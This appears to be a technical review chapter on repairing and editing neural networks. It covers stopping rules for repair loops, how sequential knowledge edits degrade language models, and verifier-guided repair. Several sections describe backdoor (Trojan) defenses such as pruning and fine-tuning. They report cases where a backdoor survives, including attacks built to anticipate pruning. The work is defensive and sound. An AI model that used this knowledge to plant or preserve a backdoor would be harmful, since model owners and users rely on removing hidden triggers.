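The simplest protection is a final test set that the engineer uses only once, after the last edit. *Model validation in machine learning* calls this a lockbox. If the result leads to another edit, the engineer needs a new test set.

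### Two checks from November 2026

In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) repaired language models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Claude proposed changes to single neurons, each meant to remove one bad habit, such as declaring the same connection twice. The researchers ran the models with and without each edit, using the same random seeds, on practice tasks they had not used to design it. They kept an edit if it removed the targeted failure, caused no new type of failure, and fixed more tasks than it broke. Finally, they tested the accepted edits together on the full set of practice tasks, using the exact McNemar test.

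They also show what limits the benefit of such an edit:

gain in accuracy = P × (r − s)

P is the probability that the edit changes the model's output. Of the changed outputs, r is the share that go from wrong to right and s the share that go from right to wrong. An edit that changes 4% of outputs can therefore raise accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. It will usually also make some right outputs wrong, because one changed token affects everything the model writes after it.

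The edits raised the smaller model's score on a standard set of 156 chip-design tasks from 31.7% to 55.4%, improving results on 63 tasks and worsening them on nine. The researchers designed the second round of edits after seeing a failure on this benchmark, so the later scores are not fully independent. As separate support, the last two rounds gained 1.3 points on 10,824 of the practice tasks, a result that would rarely occur by chance.

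The rule for single edits is lenient. If a useless edit changed the result on 20 tasks, it would fix more tasks than it broke about 41% of the time. Farazi and colleagues acknowledge that these first tests, on 128 to 512 tasks, detect only large effects. The final test guards against a useless set of edits, but it doesn't show that each edit helps. The rule for single edits also doesn't limit the number of broken tasks, so an edit that fixed 100 and broke 99 could pass. An engineer with a performance budget would have to add that limit.

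*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) reports a "no-harm" rate alongside the repair rate. Its networks have 1,218 weights and play simple repeated games against several types of opponent. Crayton altered one output of each network and asked an open DeepSeek model to find and correct the fault using only the weights. The games are small enough for a program to calculate exactly how well a network plays, so there is no sampling error within each test.

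The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 attempts and met the no-harm standard in 15. Of the three attempts that failed that standard, Crayton describes two, both patches that left the network worse. The third may have been an unreadable reply, which also counts as a failure. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are wide, at 9% to 45% for repair and 61% to 94% for no harm. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals show, because the 18 attempts were three tries at each of six networks.

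A high no-harm rate is easy to achieve, since a patch that changes nothing would always count as harmless. In this study, 11 of the 18 attempts neither repaired the network nor harmed it. The no-harm rate is also based on average results over all opponents, so a patch could count as harmless even if it made the network play worse against one of them.

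## Deciding when to stop

A repair loop can always run another round, but each further round may damage behaviour that the repair was not meant to change. The engineer therefore needs a stopping rule, and should decide in advance which model to return when the loop ends.

| Why the loop stops | Model to return | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The fault has reached its target, within the budget | The latest one | Repaired, if a final test on unused data agrees |
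| The latest edit exceeded the budget | The last accepted one | Not fully repaired, with the size of the remaining fault |
| The fault has stopped shrinking | The accepted one with the smallest remaining fault | Not fully repaired, and the diagnosis or location may be wrong |
| The loop has reached its limit on rounds | The accepted one with the smallest remaining fault | Not fully repaired, with the trend over the last few rounds |

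An edit can reach the target and exceed the budget in the same round. The engineer should then discard it, because otherwise the budget isn't a limit. It may be worth trying the same edit at half its size before giving up. Undoing an edit requires a saved copy of the last accepted model. If the loop never accepted an edit, that model is the original, and the engineer should report that the fault is still there.

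Whether a partial repair is worth keeping depends on the fault. A skin-lesion model that relies half as much on coloured patches is probably better than the original. A half-removed Trojan is less of an improvement, because an attacker can try again. If the trigger still works on 20% of images, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The owner might do better to retrain the model or stop using it.

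### Repeating an edit until it takes hold

An engineer can easily check whether an outdated fact has been corrected by asking the model for the new answer. Baghel and colleagues based their stopping rule on how MEMIT, PMET and ROME work. Each method first searches for an internal state, a list of numbers at one layer, that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights so that the model produces that state by itself. This second step is approximate, so the resulting state differs from the intended one.

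The rule compares how well the model predicts the new answers from each state:

|P(achieved) − P(intended)| ≤ 1

P is a perplexity, the average of 1/p over all the facts, where p is the probability of the new answer. It equals 1 if the model is certain of every new answer and 2 if every p is 0.5. Baghel and colleagues repeated both steps on the same 1,000 facts for up to ten rounds, stopping once the difference was at most 1. The table shows results for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of facts. Edit accuracy is the score on the strict test.

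| Round | Edit accuracy | Accuracy on reworded questions | Specificity | Perplexity on ordinary text | Difference in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.00% | 22.00% | 75.00% | 58.7 | 11,360 |
| 2 | 98.67% | 33.67% | 70.33% | 60.5 | 77 |
| 3 | 99.33% | 35.33% | 69.33% | 61.6 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 99.67% | 35.67% | 68.67% | 62.4 | 0.5 |

The second round produced most of the improvement. The last two raised edit accuracy by one point and lowered specificity by 1.66 points. They ran because P, the average of 1/p, depends heavily on the facts whose new answers have the lowest probabilities. If the model is certain of 999 new answers but gives the last one a probability of 0.0001, P is about 11. One such fact in a thousand can keep the loop going while every round disturbs the neighbouring facts a little more. An engineer willing to change at most 30% of the neighbouring answers would have stopped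 after round 2.

Repetition helped PMET even more on GPT-2 XL, raising edit accuracy from 21.67% to 99.33% over ten rounds, while specificity fell from 91.67% to 75.33%. On GPT-J, both methods wrote at least 98% of the facts in the first round, and continuing until the stopping rule applied added at most one percentage point. Repeating an edit is most useful when the first round misses many of the facts.

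The rule could also stop the loop too early. In PMET's first round on GPT-2 XL, P was already about 12,600 for the intended state, so the search had failed for some facts. If the weights had reproduced that state exactly, the difference would have been zero and the loop would have ended without writing those facts. Checking the answers directly, as ASTRA does with its safety margin, avoids this problem.

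### A loop that destroyed the model

The same procedure failed badly when Baghel and colleagues used MEMIT on Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights. Before editing, the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 30.6.

| Round | Edit accuracy, strict test | Edit success, lenient test | Specificity | Perplexity on ordinary text | Difference in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.67% | 98.00% | 29.33% | 42 | 199 |
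| 2 | 14.33% | 79.00% | 6.67% | 9,370 | 4,664 |
| 3 | 26.67% | 89.67% | 5.67% | 43,500 | 876 |
| 4 | 22.00% | 94.67% | 5.67% | 86,300 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 38.33% | 95.67% | 4.67% | 76,000 | – |

The second round erased most of the edits and much of the model's general ability. The stopping rule didn't end the loop, because the difference in P was still far above 1. The rule tracks only the edit, so it didn't detect the damage.

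The model's score on the lenient test improved in every round after the second. An engineer who used only that test would have seen 95.67% success and missed that the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

With a damage limit that let perplexity on ordinary text rise by at most half, to about 46, the loop would have kept the first round and discarded the second. A limit on specificity might have ruled out the first round as well, since that round had already changed about 70% of the neighbouring answers.

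It isn't clear why this combination failed. PMET edited the same model over several rounds without trouble, and MEMIT did not collapse either GPT model. Baghel and colleagues suspect that something in Llama-2's training combined with MEMIT's less precise updates to cause the collapse. An engineer couldn't have predicted it from the other results, which is a good reason to measure damage in every round.

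To protect neighbouring facts, Baghel and colleagues required the search for the intended state to also preserve one related answer, such as that Apple makes the iPhone. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, this raised specificity from 52% to 86% with no loss of edit accuracy. A second, slower failure occurred with PMET on Llama-2, where the loop never satisfied the stopping rule. The difference in P was 1.84 after round 2 and 1.23 after round 4, then jumped to 185.

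| Round | Edit accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 73% |
| 4 | 95% | 66% |
| 7 | 87% | 47% |
| 10 | 62% | 26% |

By round 10, perplexity on ordinary text had reached 1,414. A slightly higher threshold, 2 instead of 1, would have ended the loop at round 2 and kept the model usable. Baghel and colleagues report the round-10 model as the result because the loop reached its round limit there. In practice, an engineer should go back to a model from an earlier round.

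### Three stopping rules compared

Baghel and colleagues tried two alternatives to their rule. One stops as soon as the difference in P fails to shrink, and returns the model from the previous round. The other stops when P for the edited model changes by no more than 1 between rounds. They compared the rules on a score that combines edit accuracy, accuracy on reworded questions and specificity, and judged their own rule the most effective.

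The results, which cover ten combinations of model, method and dataset, are closer than that suggests. The small-change rule scored higher than the paper's rule in four combinations, by at most 0.67 points, and lower in two, by up to 1.67 points. The scores were equal in one, and in the other three the small-change rule had not triggered a stop by the end of the run. Its clearer disadvantage is that it needs at least two rounds and ran one round longer wherever it triggered.

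The comparison leaves out MEMIT on Llama-2, where the choice of stopping rule mattered most. The difference in P rose from 199 to 4,664 in the second round, so the rule that stops when the difference fails to shrink would have returned the first-round model and avoided the collapse.

But that rule can also stop too soon. In a run of PMET on GPT-2 XL with 739 facts, the difference rose in the second round as well, from 10,853 to 11,177. Edit accuracy rose from 29% to 72% in that round and eventually reached 99%, but the rule would have returned the model with 29% accuracy.

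Perplexity on ordinary text distinguishes the two cases, rising from 42 to 9,370 in the first and from 55.6 to 56.7 in the second. A growing difference between the intended and achieved states is therefore a reason to check for damage, but not enough by itself to stop. It is probably safest to set a damage limit for every round, test the edits directly, and allow a round or two without improvement.

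### When nobody can measure the fault

An engineer who suspects a Trojan but has never seen its trigger can't measure the attack success rate. They can measure only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the performance budget has to serve as the stopping rule.

The classic example is a pruning method that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested on three networks with known Trojans. Pruning means removing neurons. Their idea was that a Trojan often occupies neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use:

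1. Run ordinary validation inputs through the model and record how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure accuracy again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a set threshold.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed did nothing, so neither accuracy nor attack success changed. The next ones supported the Trojan, so attack success fell sharply while accuracy stayed nearly level. Finally, the loop removed neurons needed for ordinary inputs, accuracy dropped, and the loop stopped. The table shows the results of stopping at a 4% drop in accuracy and of fine-tuning a pruned network on clean data.

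| Network | Attack success before | After pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 29% |

The defender can't measure when the second phase ends. Liu and colleagues could see when the Trojan disappeared only because they had planted it. In their tests, it disappeared after they had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons. Without the trigger, a defender can't find the right percentage, so the loop continues until it has done some harm, even to a model that never had a Trojan.

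The method also depends on the Trojan occupying separate neurons. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who expected pruning, accuracy on faces fell below 23% before attack success dropped. For spoken digits, cutting attack success to 13% reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Fine-tuning after pruning still reduced attack success to zero for faces and spoken digits, and to 37% for traffic signs.

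Pruning until accuracy falls by a set amount can do little or nothing to weaken an attack. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) pruned six Trojaned spiking networks, which process information as pulses over time, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success did not change in three of the six. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so even those drops may be due to chance. A defender who tracked only accuracy could not have told whether the attack still worked.

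They tested only the pruning stage, but they expect that fine-tuning would restore accuracy without removing the Trojan. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since fine-tuning helped most where ordinary inputs used the same neurons as the Trojan. Settling the question would require testing fine-tuning on the spiking networks.

Other networks show the same weakness. In object detectors, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no pruning threshold with an acceptable trade-off. On three detectors, attack success fell below 50% only after the threshold passed 50% to 70%, and by then the detectors were failing. Against one type of attack, more pruning increased attack success. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports pruned language models that still classified more than 91% of ordinary sentences correctly but mislabelled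 roughly 28% to 36% of sentences containing a trigger.

### What a blind repair costs

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses to these methods when it has nothing to repair. For each Trojaned model, they trained a twin the same way but with too few altered images for the Trojan to take hold, and applied the same repair to both. On one standard attack, seven of the eight methods lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed it.

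One comparison by Xu and colleagues measures how much more a repair harms a model when the fault can't be seen. They used ANP, a method that switches off selected neurons. Researchers usually choose its threshold by looking at attack success on the test set, and with a threshold chosen that way, the twin lost 2.49 points. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on attack success, it lost 6.44.

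The loss from repair also depends on how much clean data the defender has. After pruning and then fine-tuning, a clean model lost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A limit on this loss that is easy to meet in one setting may therefore be impossible to meet in another.

Fine-tuning can also hide the damage that a budget is supposed to limit. In a widely used benchmark, the training settings for three of the sixteen attacks never lower the learning rate, so those models are less accurate than they could be. For one of these attacks, methods that fine-tune raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the training schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. On a poorly trained model, a loop that includes fine-tuning might never reach its budget, because the extra training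 offsets the accuracy lost to the repair.

It makes sense to look for evidence of a Trojan before attempting a repair. One of the eight methods repairs a model only if its detector finds something suspicious. Forcing that repair on a clean twin, a matching model without a Trojan, lowered its score by 3.40 points, a loss avoided by leaving the model alone. An engineer who goes ahead without being able to measure the fault can honestly report only that the budget is used up and the state of the fault is unknown.

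### When a verifier supplies new failures

Some faults are violations of a precise rule, such as limits on what an aircraft control network may advise over a given range of inputs. A program called a verifier can then search for an input that breaks the rule, known as a counterexample, or prove that there is none. Counterexample-guided repair uses it in a loop:

1. Find the weights that give the best performance while handling every counterexample found so far.
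2. Ask the verifier for an input that still breaks the rule.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

A proof is the strongest basis for stopping the loop, because it covers every input in the range and not just a test set. The loop maximises performance but doesn't guarantee any particular level, so an engineer who can accept only a limited loss of performance still has to measure that loss.

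The loop might also never end. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) worked out when it is guaranteed to end. In the first four rows of the table, the verifier always returns the input that breaks the rule by the largest margin.

| What the engineer is repairing | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| A linear model, with linear rules over a bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
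| A single neuron or linear classifier, with linear rules over a box of inputs | Yes |
| A neural network, over a bounded set of inputs | Not known |
| A neural network, over an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any of these, with a verifier that returns whichever counterexample it finds first | No |

The repair loop provably ends for linear models because a linear function takes its lowest value over a flat-sided region at a corner. The worst counterexample is therefore always a corner, and there are only finitely many corners to add to the list. This argument fails for neural networks, the models engineers usually need to repair, because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. However, Boetius and colleagues proved that if the loop ends, its result is optimal for the performance measure, at least compared with nearby weights.

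In their example for the last row, a model outputs θ − x, and the output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The engineer wants the smallest θ that works, which is 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample gives x = 1 straight away, and one correction finishes the repair.

A verifier that returns the first counterexample it finds could instead give 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on. Each time, the engineer raises θ just enough to handle the new input. θ approaches 1/2 but never gets near 1, so the repair never succeeds even though every round removes a real failure.

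A margin would solve the problem in this example. If every correction raised θ to 0.01 above the new counterexample, θ would grow by more than 0.01 in each round, and the loop would end within 100 rounds.

Stopping at the first counterexample did little harm in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that stops there with one that finds the worst counterexample, using four sets of networks that included 50 repairs of a digit classifier and 34 of aircraft control networks. Finding the worst counterexample often saved rounds, but each search took longer, so repair on those two sets usually finished sooner with the verifier that stopped early. A search that can miss counterexamples is faster still. On the digit classifier, it was about ten times as fast as the early-stopping verifier, which was then needed only when the search found nothing more.

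### When a single calculation is enough

The result about corners also led to a static repair that does better than the loops. Boetius and colleagues applied it to linear regression models that predict where an item sits in a database. Each model has a single input, so each rule has only two corners to check. The engineer can include every corner from the start, without waiting for a verifier to find them, and solve for the best weights once. The table shows how many of 100 models met a limit on their prediction error.

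| Method | Stricter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros, a repair loop | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair, a repair loop | 58% | 94% |
| One calculation over all corners | 72% | 97% |

The single calculation always finds a repair if one exists, so the 28% of models that failed under the stricter limit could not be repaired without changing the type of model. SpecRepair failed on 42%, so at least 14% of the models had a repair that it did not find. When a loop runs out of rounds, an engineer can't tell whether a repair exists and should report only that the loop did not find one.

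Guarantees of this kind are much harder to get for neural networks. Boetius and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur that is guaranteed to stop and give an optimal result, but only for networks with two-dimensional inputs, whereas even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

### A theorem that assumes progress

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for editing language models. The system stores new facts in extra copies of part of one layer and sends each question to either the original or one of the copies. After each cycle of edits, it measures the share of failed edits in each copy. If a copy's share is above a threshold, the system can delete the worst copy and train new ones on the failed examples.

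They prove that this loop brings a copy's error below the threshold in a finite number of rounds. If the error starts at r₀, the threshold is τ and each round lowers the error by at least δ, the number of rounds needed is at most

(r₀ − τ) / δ

rounded up. With an initial error of 40%, a threshold of 10% and a reduction of at least 5 points per round, that is six rounds.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on Wang and colleagues' assumption that every round of retraining lowers the error by at least the same fixed amount until it reaches the threshold. An engineer would want to know whether retraining does that. Steady progress isn't enough, because the steps can shrink. For example, an error that falls from 40% to 27.5% and then to 21.25%, halving its distance from 15% each time, will never reach a threshold of 10%.

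Baghel and colleagues' results show how such an assumption fares with another method. These are the shares of edits that still failed after each round of PMET on GPT-2 XL:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed edits | 78.3% | 34.3% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

For a threshold of 5%, the assumption holds with a δ of 3 points, the smallest reduction in any round up to the one that reached the threshold. The formula then gives a limit of 25 rounds after the first, and the loop needed four. For a threshold of 1%, no δ works because the eighth round brought no improvement, though the loop still reached the threshold in the ninth. With MEMIT on Llama-2, the second round raised the share of failed edits from 8% to 86%, which is inconsistent with any version of the assumption.

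The theorem also covers only the edits. A further theorem in *REPAIR* states that the model will remain stable without catastrophic forgetting, but its proof sketch relies on the same assumption. In Wang and colleagues' own test, 100 edits lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 65.9% to 63.3%. That drop may be acceptable, but it would exceed a 2-point budget. They also limited the number of iterations in their experiments, and performance was best with a limit in the middle of the range they tried.

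The formula is more useful if the engineer turns the assumption into a stopping rule and continues only while each round lowers the error by at least δ. With any method, the loop in the example then ends within six rounds, either because the error has reached 10% or because a round lowered it by less than δ. In the second case, the error may still be above 10%. A strict version of the rule would have stopped PMET at round 8, one round before the failures fell below 1%, so it is worth allowing one such round as long as the damage stays within the budget.

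## What happens when many repairs are made in a row

A model that has had one repair will probably need others. An engineer may correct an outdated fact in March and the use of a deprecated function in May, both in the same weights. Each repair can stay within the limit set for performance loss while the losses add up. Most of the evidence comes from writing invented facts into language models, because researchers can easily produce thousands of them.

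### Gradual and sudden damage

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli wrote facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time. For ROME, they used four random sets of 1,000 facts. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether the newest one had worked, whether earlier ones still held and whether neighbouring facts had changed. They also tested the model on four standard language tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive.

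Repeated edits with ROME degraded the model in two stages. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost neighbouring facts, earlier edits and some of its skill at the tasks. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones and left the model unable to do the tasks. MEMIT lasted longer. On GPT-J, the sudden stage came after about 1,400 edits, and the model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

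Even a single edit can make a model collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to write single facts from a collection of 21,919, each into a fresh copy of the model, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. This happened with 77 facts on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2. In the worst case on GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 45% to zero.

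Such facts make up at most 0.4% of the collection, but a long series will probably contain one. A random set of 1,000 facts has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 85 that break GPT-J, and the first will turn up within about 180 edits half the time. That fits the range in which the ROME series collapsed.

Yang, Sun and colleagues then pooled the 107 harmful facts and wrote them one after another. They tried four methods on three models, and in ten of the twelve combinations the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was one of the two exceptions, but only 23 of its 107 edits worked.

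Neither ROME nor MEMIT caused a collapse when used to edit 107 ordinary facts in a row, but MEMIT did more damage to Llama 2. ROME left the model's perplexity almost unchanged, at 37.5 compared with 37.3 before editing. MEMIT raised it to 99.8 and cut accuracy on a set of factual questions from 18.6% to 1.2%. Checking only for perplexity above 1,000 would have missed this damage.

### A mistake in ROME's code

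In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced much of the sudden damage to a programming error in the way ROME computes a subject's key. The program computes one key from the plain prompt and another by averaging over several prompts with random text added.

The denominator of the rank-one formula is (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, and k\* must be the same key throughout the formula. The code used the averaged key in C⁻¹k\* and the plain key everywhere else. If the two keys differ a lot, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the edit very large. For example, if C is the identity matrix, the averaged key is (1, 0) and the plain key is (0.01, 1), then the denominator is 0.01 instead of 1, so the edit is about 100 times too large.

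Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same error independently. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for facts that caused a collapse. Nearly all the facts that caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject, such as "Minecraft", at the start of the sentence. These models represent the first token of a text very differently from later ones. Using the averaged key throughout reduced the highest perplexity after any of these edits on GPT-2 XL from 26,085 to 70.7.

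This is the best-established cause of collapse, because changing one thing stopped the sudden failures, although the gradual damage remained. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli used the corrected code to write 5,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. Afterwards, 97.9% of the edits passed the lenient test, compared with 62.4% for the original code. But the score on neighbouring facts, where guessing would give about 50%, was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each fact went into a fresh copy of the model.

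This error may partly explain older results for ROME in long series, including the 21% success rate after 10,000 edits that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues reported. MEMIT's collapse has a different cause. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli identified the fact at which a MEMIT series had broken down and wrote only that fact into an unedited model. The model did not collapse, so the damage must have built up over the series.

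### Successive changes to code libraries

Chhetri and colleagues tested whether code models can learn many interface changes in a row. They invented changes to 140 Python functions and tried seven editing methods on three models with about 7 billion weights each. They measured Pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passes every test. The unedited models scored 1.00, which suggests the researchers kept only problems these models could already solve. Each range in the table covers the three models.

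| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Unrelated problems, one edit | Unrelated problems, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62–0.66 | 0.02–0.61 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.00–0.95 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 0.63–0.68 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.33–0.40 |
| MALMEN | 0.44–0.57 | 0.00 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.00 |
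| MEMIT | 0.23–0.58 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.81 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.25–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.37–0.91 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.26–0.55 | 0.00 | 0.36–0.75 | 0.00 |

Four of the five methods that edit a model's weights left models unable to solve any problems, including those unrelated to the changed functions. After a series of PMET repairs, the model CodeQwen produced only repetitions of "def", the Python keyword that starts a function. These programs all compiled because Python accepts "defdefdef" as a name, but none of them worked.

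GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and keeps a list of internal states, each with a replacement. When a new input produces a state close to one on the list, GRACE substitutes the replacement. This protects unrelated behaviour, but the scores of 0.52 to 0.58 don't show that the models learned the new functions, because a program that avoids those functions can also pass. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), GRACE gave the new answer to 38% of the edited questions after a series of edits, but to only 3% when the questions were reworded, the same score as the unedited model.

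Methods that keep edits outside the weights can also fail. A-GRACE adds a small trained network to match inputs to stored edits, and it failed almost completely on two of the three models. Perhaps the network matched unrelated inputs to the edits.

Chhetri and colleagues don't make clear how many edits each series contained. Their editing set has 469 examples, and they list GRACE settings of 30, 90 and 270 edits. Their results therefore show how severe the damage can get but not how quickly it sets in.

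### Forgetting earlier repairs and losing general ability

A model can forget earlier repairs without losing general ability, and the reverse can happen too. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on one fact after another, almost every new edit worked, but the model never retained more than a handful of the earlier ones. Testing each edit only right after it was made would have missed this forgetting. GPT-J edited with MEMIT also forgot some edits while it could still do the four language tasks. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its sudden collapse.

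Repairs can also persist while a model's other abilities decline. Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, on a reasoning model. At the end of the series, the model gave the new answer to 46% of the edited questions, slightly more than the 43% with single edits, but its score on unrelated questions had fallen from 15.5% to 8%.

The formula behind ROME and MEMIT suggests a simple reason for forgetting. Engineers estimate C before the first edit, so it doesn't specially protect the keys of earlier repairs, and a later edit with an overlapping key shifts the earlier output. If each later edit shifts that output by 0.05 times the size of the original correction, in unrelated directions, the combined shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 400 edits, it is 0.05 × √400 = 1, as large as the original correction.

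Some tests can make a ruined model look half-repaired because they only compare two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into Llama 3. On tests of this kind, the model then scored 49.7% on the edits, 49.3% on reworded questions and 51.3% on neighbouring facts. Using another set of facts, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that Llama 3 got 0.08% of the edited answers right after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, down from 35.7% before any editing.

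Specificity scores can also be misleading. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, an edited GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 6,275 passed its specificity test, while one with a normal perplexity of 68 failed. Anyone making many repairs to a model has to retest the earlier repairs and also test the model on some general tasks.

### Growth of the edited weights

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gradual damage, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

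| Proposed cause | Did researchers test it by intervening? |
|---|---|
| The edited weights grow | Yes, but limiting growth also limits other effects of editing |
| Edits make the new answers too certain | Yes, but the remedy probably makes the edits smaller too |
| Edits distort the dominant singular directions | Yes, but the remedy also limits growth |
| Small edits have large effects along low-variance directions | No, there is only a correlation |

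The norm of a weight matrix, a measure of its size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) tracked the norm of edited matrices over 2,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MEND, and found that it rose in every case. MEND uses a second network to compute the edits. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links the loss of general abilities under ROME to the edited matrix moving away from its original values.

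Growth is not harmful in itself. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that norms also rise during ordinary further training, which doesn't ruin the model. They suspect that the trouble is imbalance, because editing enlarges a few layers while the others stay the same. The proposed mechanism has several steps:

1. Edits accumulate in a few matrices, whose outputs become larger.
2. The edited layers make up a larger share of the model's running total.
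3. Information from the other layers then has less influence on the answer.

In this account, an edit succeeds partly by making its layer more influential, and the model loses general ability as a side effect. When Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into Llama 3 in batches of 100, the norm of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT.

Tenfold growth over 100 batches requires each batch to change the matrix by about as much as its original size, if the changes are in unrelated directions. Even if they are all in the same direction, each has to be about a tenth of the original size. Later edits may also be larger, since the size of an edit depends on v\* − Wk\*, and earlier edits may have moved Wk\* further from v\*.

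Zhang and colleagues found even stronger growth in GPT-J, where 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 106 to 20,947. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose less than sixfold. If every weight had grown by the same factor, both measures would have grown by that factor too, so most of the growth must be in relatively few weights.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues also suspected that edits make the model assign too high a probability to the new answers. The unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to the facts it knew. After editing with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches of edits, it assigned 0.99 to the new facts. They tested their suspicion by ending the search for the desired value as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. The model then kept its general ability through more edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but not with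 EMMET.

Stopping early probably also leaves a smaller gap for the edit to close, so the improvement may come from the smaller change in the weights. Early stopping alone only delayed the damage, but with a limit on the norm added, the model kept its general ability through 10,000 edits. This makes growth in the norm a likely cause. However, the limit restricts everything an edit does to the matrix, so the result doesn't establish that imbalance between layers is the mechanism.

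### Distortion of the dominant singular directions

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each b is an input direction, and each a is the matching output direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix multiplies an input's component along b₁ by the strength σ₁, outputs the result along a₁, and does the same for the other pairs. The a's and b's are called the singular directions, and the dominant ones have the largest strengths. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has strengths of 3 and 1, and its dominant direction is (1, 0).

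Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's general abilities depend mostly on the dominant directions and that repeated edits corrupt those directions. They rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 from only the strongest parts, which together made up 5% of the sum of all strengths. The model kept about 63% of its performance on four language tasks. Most of these tasks are two-way choices, so guessing may account for some of that performance.

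They then divided the directions into ten groups with equal total strength and added random changes of the same size to each group in turn. Changing the two groups with the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while changing the three with the weakest did little. This tests the effect of the directions directly, but the groups with stronger directions contain fewer of them, so each one took a larger share of the change.

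A final experiment used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into Llama 3, 100 at a time, and compared the dominant directions with the original ones after each round. Performance was stable for about ten rounds and had almost entirely gone by round 20, when individual dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the originals. But the similarity of the dominant part as a whole to the original dropped sharply only after about round 15. Performance had started to decline well before that, which counts against the idea that this distortion caused the decline.

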